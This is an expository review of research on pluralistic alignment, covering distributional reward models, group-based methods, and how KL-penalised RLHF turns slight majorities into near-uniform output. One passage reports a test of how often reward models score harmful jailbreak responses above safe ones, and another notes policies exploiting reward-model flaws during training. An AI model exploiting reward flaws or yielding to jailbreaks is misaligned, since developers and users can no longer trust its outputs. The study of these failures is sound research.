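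Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. An answer that exceeds the lower threshold 98 per cent of the time and the upper one 2 per cent of the time has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.5. If it exceeds them 69 and 31 per cent of the time, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is about 2. The two probabilities are therefore enough to find both the mean and the standard deviation. Training fits the anchors and the pairwise choices together.

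The researchers took their anchors from an existing reward model, Skywork, or from two DeepSeek language models used as judges. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on a 3-billion-parameter language model, measured on RewardBench, a public test.

| Reward model | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
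| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Anchors from Skywork | 82.1% | 82.7% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 83.8% |

Without anchors, the model that predicted a variance was about as accurate as the Bradley-Terry model, and its predicted means and standard deviations remained strongly correlated. Anchors weakened that correlation. In tests with a smaller model, using half of the anchor labels kept most of the gain in accuracy. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref vote shares was right 59.3 per cent of the time, compared with 58.2 per cent for the version with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors.

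The Bradley-Terry models and the model without anchors had no access to the extra labels, so some of the gain may come from copying a stronger scorer. The experiment also doesn't match the proof, which assumes that anchor labels reflect the same varying utility that drives people's choices. A single external scorer gives each answer one fixed verdict, which contains no direct information about how much people disagree over it. Asking several people to rate each answer would fit the proof better but would require collecting new labels.

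### Whether training uses the variance

Estimating a variance in a distributional reward model changes little if reinforcement learning then maximises only the mean reward, as it normally does. The variance affects how the means are fitted, but a normal distribution is symmetric, so whichever answer in a pair wins more than half of the choices still gets the higher mean. In the earlier example, where 60 per cent of people prefer A by 2 and 40 per cent prefer B by 4, the mean-and-variance model ranks A higher even though B has the higher average utility.

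In a direct test, Siththaranjan and colleagues collected responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get harmful answers from a chatbot, and paired a harmful response with a safe one for each prompt. The jailbreak rate is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the harmful response higher. All the models below learned from the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data.

| Score used | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
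|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance model, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance model, first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical model, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical model, first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The means did worse than a standard reward. Scoring each answer by its first percentile, a cautious estimate that penalises a large spread, did better, and for the categorical model it did not reduce accuracy on helpfulness. Fang and colleagues also found that lower percentiles worked better when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The jailbreak test involved scoring existing responses, not training a chatbot. Fang and colleagues judged quality with another single reward model, which cannot show whether a minority was better served.

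Penalising variance can harm a minority. Suppose that when the college admissions chatbot mentions the Pell Grant, the answer is worth 10 to the 20 per cent of students who need the grant and −1 to everybody else, while leaving it out is worth 0 to everyone. Mentioning it has a mean value of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A normal model that learned both figures correctly would put the first percentile at about −9, although no student loses more than 1. A categorical model would put it at −1. Both are below 0, so a cautious chatbot that judges answers by their first percentile would leave out the grant. Such caution protects a minority from answers it strongly dislikes, as in the jailbreak test, but it also blocks answers that only a minority wants.

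### A separate reward for each group

If developers can link choices to annotators, they can fit a separate reward to each group and then decide explicitly how to combine them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, choose the policy that does best for whichever group it serves worst:

max over π of { min over groups u of E[r_u(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

Here r_u is the reward for group u. The developer sets the number of groups, and an algorithm sorts annotators into them by assigning each annotator to the reward model that makes her recorded choices most probable, retraining each reward model on its own annotators, and repeating. Each reinforcement learning update is then meant to raise the reward of the group that is currently worst off.

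In the main experiment, 80 per cent of simulated annotators preferred positive film reviews and 20 per cent preferred concise ones. The small language model GPT-2 produced positive reviews that were not concise when trained with a single reward. With MaxMin-RLHF, it produced reviews that were both positive and concise. Because the two preferences are compatible, the experiment does not test what happens when satisfying one group means failing the other.

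A larger experiment used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with opposing preferences. A single reward model predicted one group's choices with 70 per cent accuracy when the groups were equal in size, 49 per cent when the other group was twice as large, and 42 per cent when it was ten times as large. The sorting algorithm placed every annotator correctly after four rounds, but their scripted preferences probably made them easier to sort than real people.

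In one pair of groups, MaxMin-RLHF's answers beat the original model's 57.5 per cent of the time by the first group's standards and 60 per cent by the second's. With a single reward model trained on ten times as many annotators from the first group as from the second, the win rates were 55.1 and 45.1 per cent. The sorting experiment used equal groups, however, so a fairer comparison is with a single reward model trained on equal groups, which had win rates of 56 and 52 per cent.

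When preferences conflict, the max-min rule ignores the size of the groups. Suppose one group wants short answers and the other wants long ones, and each person gets a utility of 1 from the length she wants and 0 from any other. Without a KL penalty, the rule gives short and long answers half the time each, whether the groups split 60 to 40 or 99 to 1. The rule also requires comparing reward levels between groups, which is impossible from choice data, as explained earlier.

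A small group also provides little data for learning its reward. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026) repeated the film-review experiment and found that MaxMin-RLHF needed a minority share of about 20 per cent before the two groups did similarly well. The bound on the error in a group's reward shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If 100 of 10,000 comparisons come from the minority, the bound is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. The policy is then strongly optimised to please the minority, using a poor estimate of what the minority wants.

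Their remedy is to learn one set of features from everyone's choices and fit only the feature weights separately for each group. The table shows how well both methods served the minority in two tasks, writing film reviews and solving school math problems. Training on the true rewards would have scored 0.81 on the reviews and 0.41 on the math problems.

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, shared features | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, shared features |
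|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing features helped most when the minority was small. In mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF did better once the minority reached 15 per cent. The groups in these tests were designed to share some tastes. For example, the majority wanted concise reviews, and the minority wanted reviews that were mostly positive but also concise. A minority whose tastes nobody shares would gain less from other people's data.

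Noise is a problem for both methods. If careless annotators form their own group, the reward learned for them will barely distinguish between answers. Mukherjee and colleagues derive a result in which the worst-off group is the one whose reward, combined with the reference model, spreads choices most evenly across answers. A careless group could fit that description, in which case training would optimize for differences that arose by chance. Assigning each person to one group also discards her ambivalence, and if she disagrees with the rest of her group, her preferences are again pooled with theirs.

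### Guarantees for overlapping groups

People belong to many groups at once, such as an age group and a profession, and a separate policy for every combination would leave little data for each. Brodkey and colleagues propose keeping one policy per named group. A user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted mixture of those groups' policies, and each comparison she makes updates all of them. The developer must choose the groups beforehand and know each user's memberships, both in training and when the chatbot answers.

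With enough data, Nash learning's distortion guarantee holds within every named group, measured against the best single policy for that group. Small groups need more data because the main part of the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants in the group. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, matching the accuracy for the whole population takes about 100 times as many participants overall.

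The researchers tested the method on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, simulating one comparison per person and grouping people by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. Average distortion in the worst-served group was 1.08 with the method and 1.28 with Nash learning. With noisier simulated choices (a consistency k of 4), the figures were 1.09 and 1.27. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12 in the first test, so at least one group did worse under Nash learning's single policy for everyone than under random choice. The researchers chose the groups after examining a reserved sample of the data and deliberately included some with unusual tastes, which probably increased the method's advantage.

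The guarantee does little to protect minorities within a group. Brodkey and colleagues derive a tighter bound that depends on how far the best single policy falls short of giving every member her favourite answer. If all members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the shortfall is zero and distortion approaches 1. In a group firmly divided 60/40 over answer length, the shortfall is 0.4. As in a whole population, even a distortion of 1 can leave the minority with nothing. The guarantee also assumes that everyone chooses with the same consistency, so a group with many careless members would look more indifferent than it is.

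### Ensembles and juries

Developers can preserve the proportions in which people voted without knowing the groups or the annotators' identities. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a weighted ensemble of reward models. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of answers A and B, the share of the weight held by models that score A above B equals A's share of the votes. The first model learns from the vote shares, and each later one learns from the remaining error. A developer can then train a separate policy on each reward model and show users answers from several policies, let them choose a policy, or draw one at random in proportion to the weights.

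On four datasets, ensembles of two to four reward models were often enough to get a lower error than any single model that always predicts one winner. When people split 60/40 between two responses, such a model has a squared error of at least 0.16. An ensemble has no error if it gives a weight of 0.6 to a reward that favors the majority's choice and 0.4 to one that favors the other response. A single Bradley-Terry model that scores the majority's choice 0.41 higher would also have no error if its predicted probability counted. Halpern and colleagues count only which response scores higher, because they think this largely determines what a trained policy does. The ensemble's advantage therefore depends on reinforcement learning turning small differences in score into one-sided output.

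The method needs several votes on each pair, and it counts mistaken votes as real preferences. In the earlier example of careless annotators who all prefer short answers, it gives 40 per cent of the weight to rewards that favour long answers, which nobody wants. A small number of votes also gives an imprecise estimate of how the population is split. With four votes per pair, even an ensemble that matches a 60/40 population exactly has an expected squared error of 0.06 against the recorded vote shares.

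Halpern and colleagues prove that developers can remove rewards that disagree unusually often with the population without losing much calibration. This could filter out some noise, but it could also filter out the preferences of a small minority. Suppose two camps disagree on every pair of options, and the developer removes any reward that disagrees with people more than eleven times as often as the best possible reward does. In a 60/40 population, the minority's reward disagrees only 1.5 times as often, so it stays. In a 95/5 population, it disagrees 19 times as often, so the developer removes it.

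An ensemble that matches the votes on every pair may not recover the real camps either. Suppose half of people rank three answers A-B-C and the other half rank them C-B-A, so the votes on every pair split evenly. An ensemble with half its weight on B-A-C and half on C-A-B matches those splits, but half its weight ranks B first, and B is nobody's first choice.

If annotators' identities are available, a developer can instead model each person individually and have the models vote. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) describes a jury of personal reward models, each a weighted combination of a few shared reward functions. The chatbot produces several candidate answers, each juror's model ranks them, and a voting rule selects one. Because the votes are explicit, developers can check which jurors supported the winner and change the rule. They can also recruit new jurors as values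 change, fitting only the new jurors' weights.

Freedman tested this on simulated annotators whose moral views were meant to resemble those of people in the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. Juries of 30 chose between answers to three questions, about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules usually picked the same winner in seven of the nine combinations of century and question. When jurors came from all three centuries, the rules usually agreed on only one of the three questions. On gender equality, two rules most often picked the 16th-century jury's favourite and two picked the 20th-century jury's. A mixed jury's ballots record minority views, but the voting rule determines whether those views affect the answer.

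Rankings also discard how strongly people feel. Freedman notes that multiplying all of a juror's weights by the same positive number leaves her ballot unchanged. A careless annotator's inconsistent choices tend to produce small fitted weights, but her juror still casts a full vote, and chance partly determines which way it goes. An ambivalent person who chooses short answers 60 per cent of the time becomes a juror who always votes for them.

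Juries can also miss small groups. If 10 per cent of people hold a view, a random jury of 30 has about a 4 per cent chance of including none of them. For a view held by 1 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent. Even well-represented minorities usually lose the vote. If 60 per cent of people prefer the short answer, a random jury of 30 picks it about 86 per cent of the time, with ties broken at random, so majority voting exaggerates the split as it does in panels of annotators. Chua and colleagues warn that methods designed for diverse preferences can still fail to be plural if they end up selecting one target. Drawing a single juror for each answer and following her choice would keep the 60/40 split, but any careless mistake she made would then decide the answer.

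## How training turns a small majority into near-certainty

The exact solution to the KL-penalised objective shows that reinforcement learning turns small differences in score into one-sided output at the settings developers usually choose.

### Solving the objective

For a single prompt, define a policy π* by multiplying the reference model's probability of each response by the exponential of its score divided by beta:

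π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives r(y) = β · log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β · log Z, and putting this into the objective turns it into

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

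Z cancels when the formula is applied to two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that people choose A. If p is the share of people's choices that favour A, then

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

After training, the odds between two responses equal the reference model's odds times the human odds raised to the power 1/β. The same formula applies to whole classes of responses, such as short and long ones, if all the responses in a class have the same score.

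Suppose people choose short answers 60 per cent of the time, the reference model gives short and long answers equally often, and beta is 0.1. People's odds of choosing a short answer are 1.5 to 1. The optimal policy raises these odds to the power of 1/beta, or 10, which makes them about 58 to 1, so it gives short answers 98.3 per cent of the time. A policy that kept the 60/40 split would score 0.241, from an average reward of 0.243 minus a penalty of 0.002. Giving only short answers would score 0.336, from a reward of 0.405 minus a penalty of 0.069. The optimal policy scores 0.338, barely more than a policy that never gives the long answers the minority prefers.

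| People's choices | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 52% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 69.2% | 98.3% | over 99.9999% |
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 94.1% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

With a beta of 1, the model's output keeps the split in people's choices, and a higher beta makes the output more even. A beta below 1 exaggerates the majority, and *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose a value between 0.01 and 0.1. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model but has the same optimal policy, so it does not avoid the problem.

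With an 80/20 split and a beta of 0.1, the minority response appears about once in a million replies, even with the KL penalty. Some researchers nevertheless describe the penalty as a protection against collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too, but that probability can be this small.

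### Why the stated beta can mislead

Only the ratio of score to beta affects the solution, so multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing beta by ten. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model sets the scale of the scores, but developers often change it afterwards. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) describes normalising the scores as part of the standard recipe, to keep training stable. Subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the policy, but dividing the scores by their spread does. Two developers who both report a beta of 0.1 may therefore sharpen preferences by very different amounts.

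An overconfident reward model has a similar effect. If it predicts an 80/20 split for a pair that people split 60/40, its score difference is 1.39 instead of 0.41, and even with a beta of 1, the trained model gives the majority's answer 80 per cent of the time. A beta of about 3.4 would restore the 60/40 split. Xiao and colleagues suggest that beta can correct the reward model's calibration this way, though a single beta only works if the error is about the same size on every pair.

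The code may not apply the intended penalty either. Calculating the exact KL divergence requires summing over every possible text, so developers estimate it from the responses the policy produces. They can subtract the estimate from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined two common estimators in both positions and found that only one of the four combinations pushed the model in the right direction on average. Another gave an average push of zero, so training should behave as if there were no penalty, whatever the value of beta. GRPO, a popular algorithm for training on checkable answers, uses a third combination, which trained stably in their experiments but does not optimise the stated objective.

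The formula describes the end of training, but developers may stop earlier. If they stop when the log odds have moved halfway to their final value, a beta of 0.1 acts like a beta of 0.2, and short answers make up 88 per cent of the output instead of 98.3 per cent. Xiao and colleagues say public information suggests OpenAI has used early stopping, but they object that it only slows progress towards a biased target. A developer who wanted a particular split would also have to know when to stop, and different prompts may reach their targets at different speeds.

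### The reference model's preferences

Even a beta of 1 preserves the split in people's choices only if the reference model is equally likely to give either answer. Suppose it gives long answers nine times as often as short ones. With a beta of 1, a reward model that perfectly represents a 60/40 split in favour of short answers produces a chatbot that gives them only 14 per cent of the time. With a beta of 0.1, the figure is 87 per cent. A beta of about 0.16 would give 60 per cent here, but a different value would be needed for a pair of answers with different odds under the reference model.

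Xiao and colleagues call this effect an algorithmic bias, and they use "preference collapse" mainly for cases where the reference model strongly favours one response. To look for such cases, they generated two responses to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The reference model's probability for the first response, relative to the second, was usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's was often in between. They suggest that differences in length may be the cause, because a text's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, twenty extra tokens with a probability of 0.8 each make a text about 87 times less probable.

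A ratio of 87 to 1 between two particular texts doesn't mean that the model gives short answers 87 times as often as long ones. There are far more possible long answers than short ones, so each long answer can be very improbable even if the model usually writes at length. To measure the bias that matters to readers, researchers would have to group responses by length or viewpoint and compare the totals.

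### Matching people's choices

Xiao and colleagues worked out what should replace the KL penalty if the goal is to reproduce the reward model's proportions. Suppose the objective is the sum of π_i · [r_i + R(π_i)], where π_i is the probability of response i and R is an unknown function. At the maximum, r_i + R(π_i) + π_i · R′(π_i) must be the same for every response. Matching the proportions requires each score to equal log π_i plus a constant, so

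R(π) + π · R′(π) = −log π + constant

The solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that do not affect the maximum. The average of −log π over a policy's responses is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across possible responses. The method, called preference matching, therefore maximises reward plus entropy, with a weight of exactly 1 on the entropy and no reference model.

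In practice, this objective produced bad text. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the entropy term rewards a policy for spreading its output over them. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text's tokens are, and a high value usually indicates poor writing. The small model OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. The gap was smaller for the larger Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 compared with 5.48, but one of its answers repeated the word "thank" over and over.

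Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to responses whose probability under the reference model exceeded a threshold. Less probable responses still incurred the usual KL penalty. They measured success by the KL divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of generated responses, where a lower value is better.

| | Llama-2-7B, standard | Llama-2-7B, matching | OPT-1.3B, standard | OPT-1.3B, matching |
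|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from reward model | 2.23 | 1.57 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| Length in tokens | 108 | 254 | 110 | 229 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 | 6.81 | 7.08 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 | 1.85 | 1.71 |

The divergence fell by about 29 per cent for Llama with a beta of 1, and by about 41 per cent for OPT with a beta of 0.1. With the settings reversed, the best improvements were about 13 per cent for Llama and 24 per cent for OPT. In these experiments, beta also rescales the reward model's preferences, so it changes the target as well as the training.

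The remaining divergence is large. A model that was certain of a response to which the reward model gave a 21 per cent chance would have a divergence of about 1.57. The answers also became more than twice as long, and entropy fell, although the method is supposed to preserve variety. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may concentrate the output on responses that were already probable under the reference model. Their measure compares the chatbot with the reward model, not with people, and it uses particular texts, so it does not show whether the chatbot expressed minority preferences more often.

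### Separating variety from the reference model

The KL penalty combines two terms that developers can separate. One rewards entropy, and the other, called cross-entropy, penalises responses that the reference model considers improbable. Standard training gives both the same weight, beta. Slocum and colleagues give entropy its own weight, alpha, in a method they call Soft Preference Learning. The optimal odds become

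[π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)]^(β/α) × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/α)

With an alpha of 1 and a beta of 0.1, a 60/40 split in favour of short answers stays at 60/40 if the reference model favours neither answer. If the reference model favours the short answer by 99 to 1, its influence shrinks to about 1.6 to 1, and 70 per cent of the output is short answers. With the same reference model, standard training would produce more than 99 per cent short answers whether beta was 1 or 0.1.

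Slocum and colleagues call the ratio of alpha to beta a global temperature. A chatbot's ordinary temperature setting controls how random the choice of each token is. Raising it increases variety, but one odd token can derail the rest of the answer. Raising the global temperature instead evens out the probabilities of whole responses without changing their order, so the best response remains the most probable.

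The researchers tested Soft Preference Learning by training Mistral-7B models on HH-RLHF with a version that needs no separate reward model. They generated 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and paired each of three measures of variety with each of three measures of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than raising the ordinary temperature on all nine pairs, and beat every other sampling method they tried on six. When they asked for short stories about a doctor, the standard model kept reusing the name Amelia. At an ordinary temperature of 1.4 its text began to break down, while a model with a global temperature of 2 wrote more varied stories with less damage to the text.

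Quality still fell as global temperature rose. With a beta of 0.1, representing choices in proportion requires a global temperature of 10, but the best results came well below that. A global temperature of 2 turns a 60/40 split into 88/12, which is much less extreme than 98.3 per cent but still far from proportional.

Variety also helps when a model can make several attempts at a problem. The table shows how often at least one attempt was right on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

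| Problems and attempts | Standard | Ordinary temperature 1.1 | Global temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 1 attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 54.1% | 58.3% |
| Medium, 1 attempt | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Medium, 128 attempts | 85.3% | 80.2% | 81.1% |

The gain was limited to hard problems with many attempts. With min-p sampling added, which removes improbable tokens, results on hard problems were mixed. The standard model did best on GSM8K, and Soft Preference Learning did best on MATH, a harder set. A global temperature of 1.1 would still turn a 60 per cent majority into 97.6 per cent, so these results provide little evidence about proportional representation.

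In a more relevant test, the models gave 32 answers to each of 60 political statements, and a language model rated how far each answer agreed with the statement. A global temperature of 2 produced a wider range of positions than standard training. But Slocum and colleagues did not compare the answers with the opinions of a population, so the proportions of the models' answers may not match how common each opinion is.

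Removing the reference model is riskier. Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise posts, replacing the KL penalty with a reward for entropy. At a learning rate where standard training was stable, all three sizes began to exploit flaws in the reward model. At a tenth of that rate, the smallest model improved, but it did about as well without the entropy reward. The middle-sized model failed with every entropy weight they tried.

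They attribute the difference to how each term acts when a policy drifts from the reference model. A KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back, whereas an entropy term rewards improbable text, whatever makes it improbable. They tested one task with one training run per setting, so chance may explain some of the differences between model sizes. Soft Preference Learning keeps the cross-entropy penalty, which retains some of the pull toward the reference model. But Slocum and colleagues trained on a fixed set of comparisons, and Çağatan and Akgün note that a related method without a reference model also works well on fixed data. Soft Preference Learning has not been tested with a policy that learns from its own new responses.

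### Whether reverse KL is to blame

Another common explanation for collapse is the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, while forward KL averages over the target's. Suppose a target splits evenly between short and long answers, and a policy gives short ones 99 per cent of the time. Reverse KL is then 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. If the policy never gives a long answer, reverse KL rises only to 0.69, but forward KL becomes infinite.

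Researchers call reverse KL mode-seeking because a policy that cannot match the whole target can reduce the divergence by concentrating on one of the target's peaks, or modes. They call forward KL mode-covering because leaving out a peak increases that divergence sharply. RLHF uses reverse KL, which makes it an obvious possible cause of lost variety. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the loss of variety in models trained on checkable answers to reverse KL. These models often get better at solving a problem on the first try but worse at solving it in many tries. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that a different divergence helps preserve variety.

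GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that this explanation confuses the divergence from the reference model with the divergence from the target. The objective penalises the policy's reverse KL from the reference model, but maximising that objective is equivalent to minimising the policy's reverse KL from the target, π*, as derived above. If 98.3 per cent of the answers under π* are short, a policy that matches π* exactly has zero forward and reverse KL from it. The collapse is already in the target, so even an algorithm that covers every mode perfectly would reproduce it.

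Near-certainty can arise in two ways. The exponent 1/β turns linear differences in reward into exponential differences in probability. And if two responses have the same reward, training leaves their relative odds as they were in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A model that initially gives one of two correct solutions 99 times as often as the other should still do so after training.

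Nor does adding a forward KL penalty mean that training minimises forward KL from π*. It creates a different target, which GX-Chen and colleagues show can also concentrate on one region. For two answers, the optimal probabilities are

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ is the number that makes them add up to 1. With equal reference odds and a beta of 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes 89/11, and an 80/20 split becomes about 97/3. With a beta of 0.01, the 60/40 split becomes 99/1. So forward KL also sharpens preferences, but much less than reverse KL does at the same beta. Li and colleagues are therefore right that the choice of divergence matters, even though mode-seeking is not the main reason that the standard target is so one-sided.

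*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward and argues that the KL penalty only counteracts it. The formula supports this. With no penalty, even a 51/49 split becomes 100/0, and a stronger penalty moves the output back towards the reference model. Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both attribute the bias to the KL penalty. The penalty does pass on the reference model's preferences, but the exponent becomes large because the penalty is weak relative to the reward.

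GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward of good responses that the reference model rarely gives. With a beta of 0.1, a correct solution 99 times less probable than another needs a bonus of 0.46 to become equally probable. They report more variety without a loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But their method makes all good responses equally probable, so it would turn a 60/40 preference into 50/50 if both answers counted as good.

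*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead divides each outcome's reward by its probability, so the trained policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Ordinary reward-model scores don't suit this method because they have no fixed zero. If the short answer scores 0.41 and the long one 0, the policy gives only short answers. Adding ten to both scores leaves people's predicted choices unchanged but reduces short answers to 51 per cent of the output. To preserve the 60/40 split, a developer would have to use the exponential of each score as the reward.

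### A preference for familiar text

The accounts above all concern the training algorithm. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that preference data are also responsible, because annotators tend to favour familiar, predictable text. They draw on psychological research showing that people like what they have seen before and judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. They represent the reward as

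r(y) = true value + w · log π_ref(y)

where w is the strength of the preference for typical text, and the reference model's probability measures how typical a response is. Putting this into the optimal policy raises the reference model's probabilities to the power 1 + w/β. If two jokes are equally good, any positive w therefore makes the more typical one even more common than it was in the reference model.

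The researchers estimated w from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating. Annotators tended to rate the more typical response as more helpful, and the estimate of w was 0.57 using one language model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another.

This is good evidence that annotators favour typical text, but it doesn't show why. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and clear, well-organised writing may also be more predictable. And if people simply enjoy familiar writing, their choice is a real preference, not a bias.

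The size of the effect is also uncertain. If w is 0.57 and beta is 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and two equally good jokes with reference odds of 60/40 end up at about 94/6. But the researchers estimated w from log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. If "per token" means an average, a w of 0.57 is equivalent to 0.0057 on the total log-probability of a 100-token answer. The exponent would then be about 1.06, and the odds would barely change.

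The jump from 60 to 98.3 per cent occurs even when the reward model represents people's choices perfectly, so the preference for typical text isn't needed to explain it. That preference could explain why training favours one answer when people would otherwise have no preference. The two mechanisms can operate together, and a low beta in the formula strengthens both.

The proposed remedy requires no retraining. A user asks for five jokes about coffee, with their probabilities, instead of one joke. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that, in creative writing, this method produces 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request and recovers about two-thirds of the variety the model had before preference training. A chatbot that gives the same answer every time may therefore still be able to produce others.

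The technique may work as well without the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking for all possible answers to questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers, Llama 8B covered 93.8 per cent of the possibilities when asked for probabilities and 92.4 per cent when not. GPT-4o covered 87.2 per cent with probabilities and 92.8 per cent without. Either way, the user has to ask for alternatives, which someone who wants a single answer has no reason to do.

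### When sharpening is useful

Sharpening helps when the minority choices are mistakes. If everybody prefers short answers and the 60/40 split comes from careless annotators, a chatbot that gives short answers 98.3 per cent of the time is closer to what people want than one that gives them 60 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 101 such annotators would pick the short answer about as often as the sharpened chatbot does. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noise in the data may be one reason quality fell when they preserved more of the minority's choices.

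A low beta also keeps out poor answers. Suppose a prompt has one good answer and nine poor ones, all equally probable under the reference model, and raters prefer the good one to each poor one by 90 to 10. With a beta of 1, the poor answers together make up half of the output. With a beta of 0.1, they almost disappear. Real prompts have far more than nine possible poor answers, so a chatbot that reproduced every pairwise split could give bad answers most of the time.

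If 60 per cent of readers prefer short replies and 40 per cent prefer long ones, a chatbot that cannot tell them apart will suit them more often by favouring short replies than by matching the 60/40 split, even when the minority preference is real. This argument is strongest when the options exclude each other, as short and long replies do. A reply about how to reduce income inequality can describe several views, including the minority's, and how common each is.

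The argument also concerns a single reply, but a chatbot gives millions. Someone who prefers long answers 40 per cent of the time will get them in less than 2 per cent of replies, however often she uses the chatbot. Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about synonyms. If people choose one word over another 55 per cent of the time, a beta of 0.1 raises the preferred word's share to 88 per cent, although nobody benefits from seeing the other word less often. Slocum and colleagues cite Kobak and colleagues, who found that words ChatGPT favours became much more common in academic writing after its release. That is consistent with sharpening, but word counts cannot show which stage of training led ChatGPT to favour those words.

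Sharpening can also make repeated attempts less useful. Slocum and colleagues imagine a geometry problem for which 60 per cent of the preferred solutions use one technique and 40 per cent use another, but only the less popular technique works. A model that keeps the 60/40 split will almost always try the working technique at least once in ten attempts. If training raises the popular technique's share to 98.3 per cent, the chance of that falls to 16 per cent.

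Beta is a poor tool for choosing between these cases. The value that best keeps a policy from exploiting the reward model may not remove the right amount of noise. Beta also has the same effect on a 60/40 split whether carelessness or ambivalence caused it. Xiao and colleagues want to match people's proportions only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. A developer could use a separate setting for those prompts, but would first have to identify them, which ordinary reward models do badly.

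## Whether trained language models give narrower answers

If training sharpens preferences as the formula predicts, a language model's answers should become more uniform during preference training, and the majority's choice should become more common. Early studies found signs of this. Kirk and colleagues (2024), reviewed in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), found that RLHF reduced variety both among repeated answers to one prompt and across prompts. A year earlier, according to *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026), Santurkar and colleagues found that models tuned on human feedback leaned left relative to US demographic groups and poorly reflected the views of some people, such as those aged 65 and over.

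### Repetition within and between models

The best-known later study is *Artificial Hivemind*, by Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025). They collected 26,070 open-ended questions that people had asked a chatbot and chose 100 for testing. More than 70 models answered each question 50 times, at settings that allow considerable randomness. The main results cover 25 of those models.

To measure repetition, Jiang and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each text into a vector, and calculated the cosine similarity of pairs of vectors. Cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and near 0 for unrelated texts. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to one question had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, although they call this only a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

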